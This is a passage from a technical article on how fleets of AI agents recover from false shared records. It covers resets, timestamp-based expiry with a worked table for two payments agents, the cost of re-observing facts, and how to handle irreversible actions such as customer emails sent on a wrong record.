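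The last step usually requires a reset number on every message. After reset 7, a machine ignores a message marked 6, however late it arrives.

Every agent that might hold the false claim has to take part, or one of them may pass it back to the rest. If both payments agents clear their inputs and ignore old messages, Agent 2 reads the probe and finds no fault, and neither agent has any reason to believe there is one.

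A nightly reset would clear every false entry within a day, even if no one noticed the error. But while Dijkstra's ring can restart with every number at 0, a fleet with an empty memory has to observe its environment again to get a correct picture of it. In StateWise's test with the removed record, the agent couldn't do this and reached a correct outcome in fewer than half the runs.

A limited repair may preserve more useful work. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares three methods of recovery on 100 tasks with deliberate faults. Choosing a repair for each type of failure succeeded in 98.8% of cases, making a whole new plan in 93.8%, and trying again in 94.5%. With only one repair attempt allowed, the rates were 94.0%, 88.2% and 85.3% respectively. The test favoured targeted repair because its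 designers had defined the types of failure in advance. An unfamiliar false entry might be harder to match with the right repair.

Clearing the shared records does not help if an agent itself remains faulty. When an agent's answers become worse, *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sends work to other agents until test tasks show that the faulty one has recovered.

### Letting entries expire

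The third classical method removes entries automatically unless someone observes the fact again. It needs no detection and no pause in the fleet's work:

1. An agent that observes a fact stamps the observation with the current time.
2. A derived claim gets the *oldest* stamp among the claims it rests on. If an agent can derive the claim in several ways, it keeps the way with the newest stamp.
3. An agent that passes on a claim leaves the stamp unchanged.
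4. Every agent deletes a claim when its stamp reaches a fixed age.
5. Agents that can observe the fact do so often enough to replace true claims before they expire.

Suppose the payments agents delete claims after 12 minutes. They still have the circular rules, send each other their conclusions every minute, and agree on the time. The probe last reports a fault at 09:10, and the database recovers at 09:11. The table compares this method with a version in which every message restarts the 12-minute countdown.

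| Time | Event | Expiry if each message restarts the clock | Expiry counted from the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The probe reports a fault | 09:22 | 09:22 |
| 09:15 | The probe reports no fault, but Agent 2 still has Agent 1's report | 09:27 | 09:22 |
| 09:21 | The agents are still repeating each other's claims | 09:33 | 09:22 |
| 09:22 | The original observation is 12 minutes old | 09:34 | Both agents drop the claims |

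If each message about a claim restarts its expiry timer, the false belief lasts as long as the agents keep repeating it, even though a message shows only that another agent still holds the claim. If the timer runs from the observation instead, the belief expires 11 minutes after the recovery.

The stamps also show why this works for a corrupted record. Let a mean that payments are failing and b that the database is unhealthy, as before, and write T for a stamp. The observations are c (payments run through the database), d (the payments service has connections open) and e (the probe reports a fault). Then

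- Tₐ = min(T_b, T_c)
- T_b = max(Tₑ, min(Tₐ, T_d)).

The agents keep renewing c and d, since both are still true. But once the probe stops reporting a fault, Tₑ no longer increases. From then on, Tₐ can be no newer than the stamp on b that Agent 1 received, and T_b can be no newer than Tₑ or the stamp on a that Agent 2 received. Going round the circle therefore never gives a claim a newer stamp.

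A fault might create a false claim with a wrong timestamp. If the software rejects timestamps in the future, the claim's timestamp can be no later than the time of the fault, so the claim disappears within 12 minutes of the fault. Recovery time is therefore limited even though the dependencies are circular. Someone still has to protect the clocks and the expiry time itself.

The 12-minute limit is close to the shortest useful one. In the chain with Agent 3, which answers customers, probe readings are up to 11 minutes old before new ones arrive. With a limit under 11 minutes, true warnings would sometimes vanish during an outage. To tolerate one missed reading, the limit would have to rise by five minutes, and false claims could then last five minutes longer.

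### The cost of looking again

Expiry requires new observations even when nothing has changed. A fleet that rereads 1,000 facts every five minutes takes 288,000 readings a day. This may be practical if each reading is an automatic probe, but not if a language model has to read a long log or a person has to answer a question. StateWise needs fewer checks because it examines only records that affect a proposed action. However, other false records stay in the memory, and an agent that only answers questions may still repeat them.

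Some facts can't be observed twice. A customer may have explained a problem by phone and then become unreachable, or a test may have run on a machine that no longer exists. If the record of such a fact expires, the fleet loses information that may still be true. An operator can keep the record as a dated report, such as "the customer said on 3 March that the parcel had not arrived". But if the record was false from the start, this preserves the error, and no later observation will correct it.

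Records of completed actions shouldn't expire either. A refund that an agent paid last month is still paid, and if the "done" mark disappears, another agent might pay it again. It is better to rebuild these records from receipts. The right repair depends on the type of entry, and a fleet that applies one expiry rule to its whole memory will probably delete some entries it still needs and keep others too long.

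### Actions that outlast the record

Correcting a record doesn't undo what agents did while it was wrong. Suppose Agent 3 relies on a false record that payments are failing and emails a warning to 200 customers at 09:16. The fleet corrects the record at 09:22, but the customers already have the emails. Agent 3 can send a correction if it can identify which emails were based on the false record.

An expired entry should therefore leave the agents' working memory but remain in a log. Ding and colleagues argue that commitments outside an agent must stay traceable to the stored information that authorised them. They also describe rollback, or restoring an earlier state, as the rarest capability in the systems they survey. Even a complete rollback covers only what the software controls, so it can restore a file or a memory but cannot undo an email that someone has read.

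Self-stabilisation permits any number of wrong actions before the system recovers, so a fleet needs a separate rule for actions it can't reverse. Ordinary software could hold such an action until the probe takes a new reading. It would have held Agent 3's emails at 09:16, read "no fault" at 09:20, and cancelled them. In a real outage, the same rule would delay the warning by up to five minutes.
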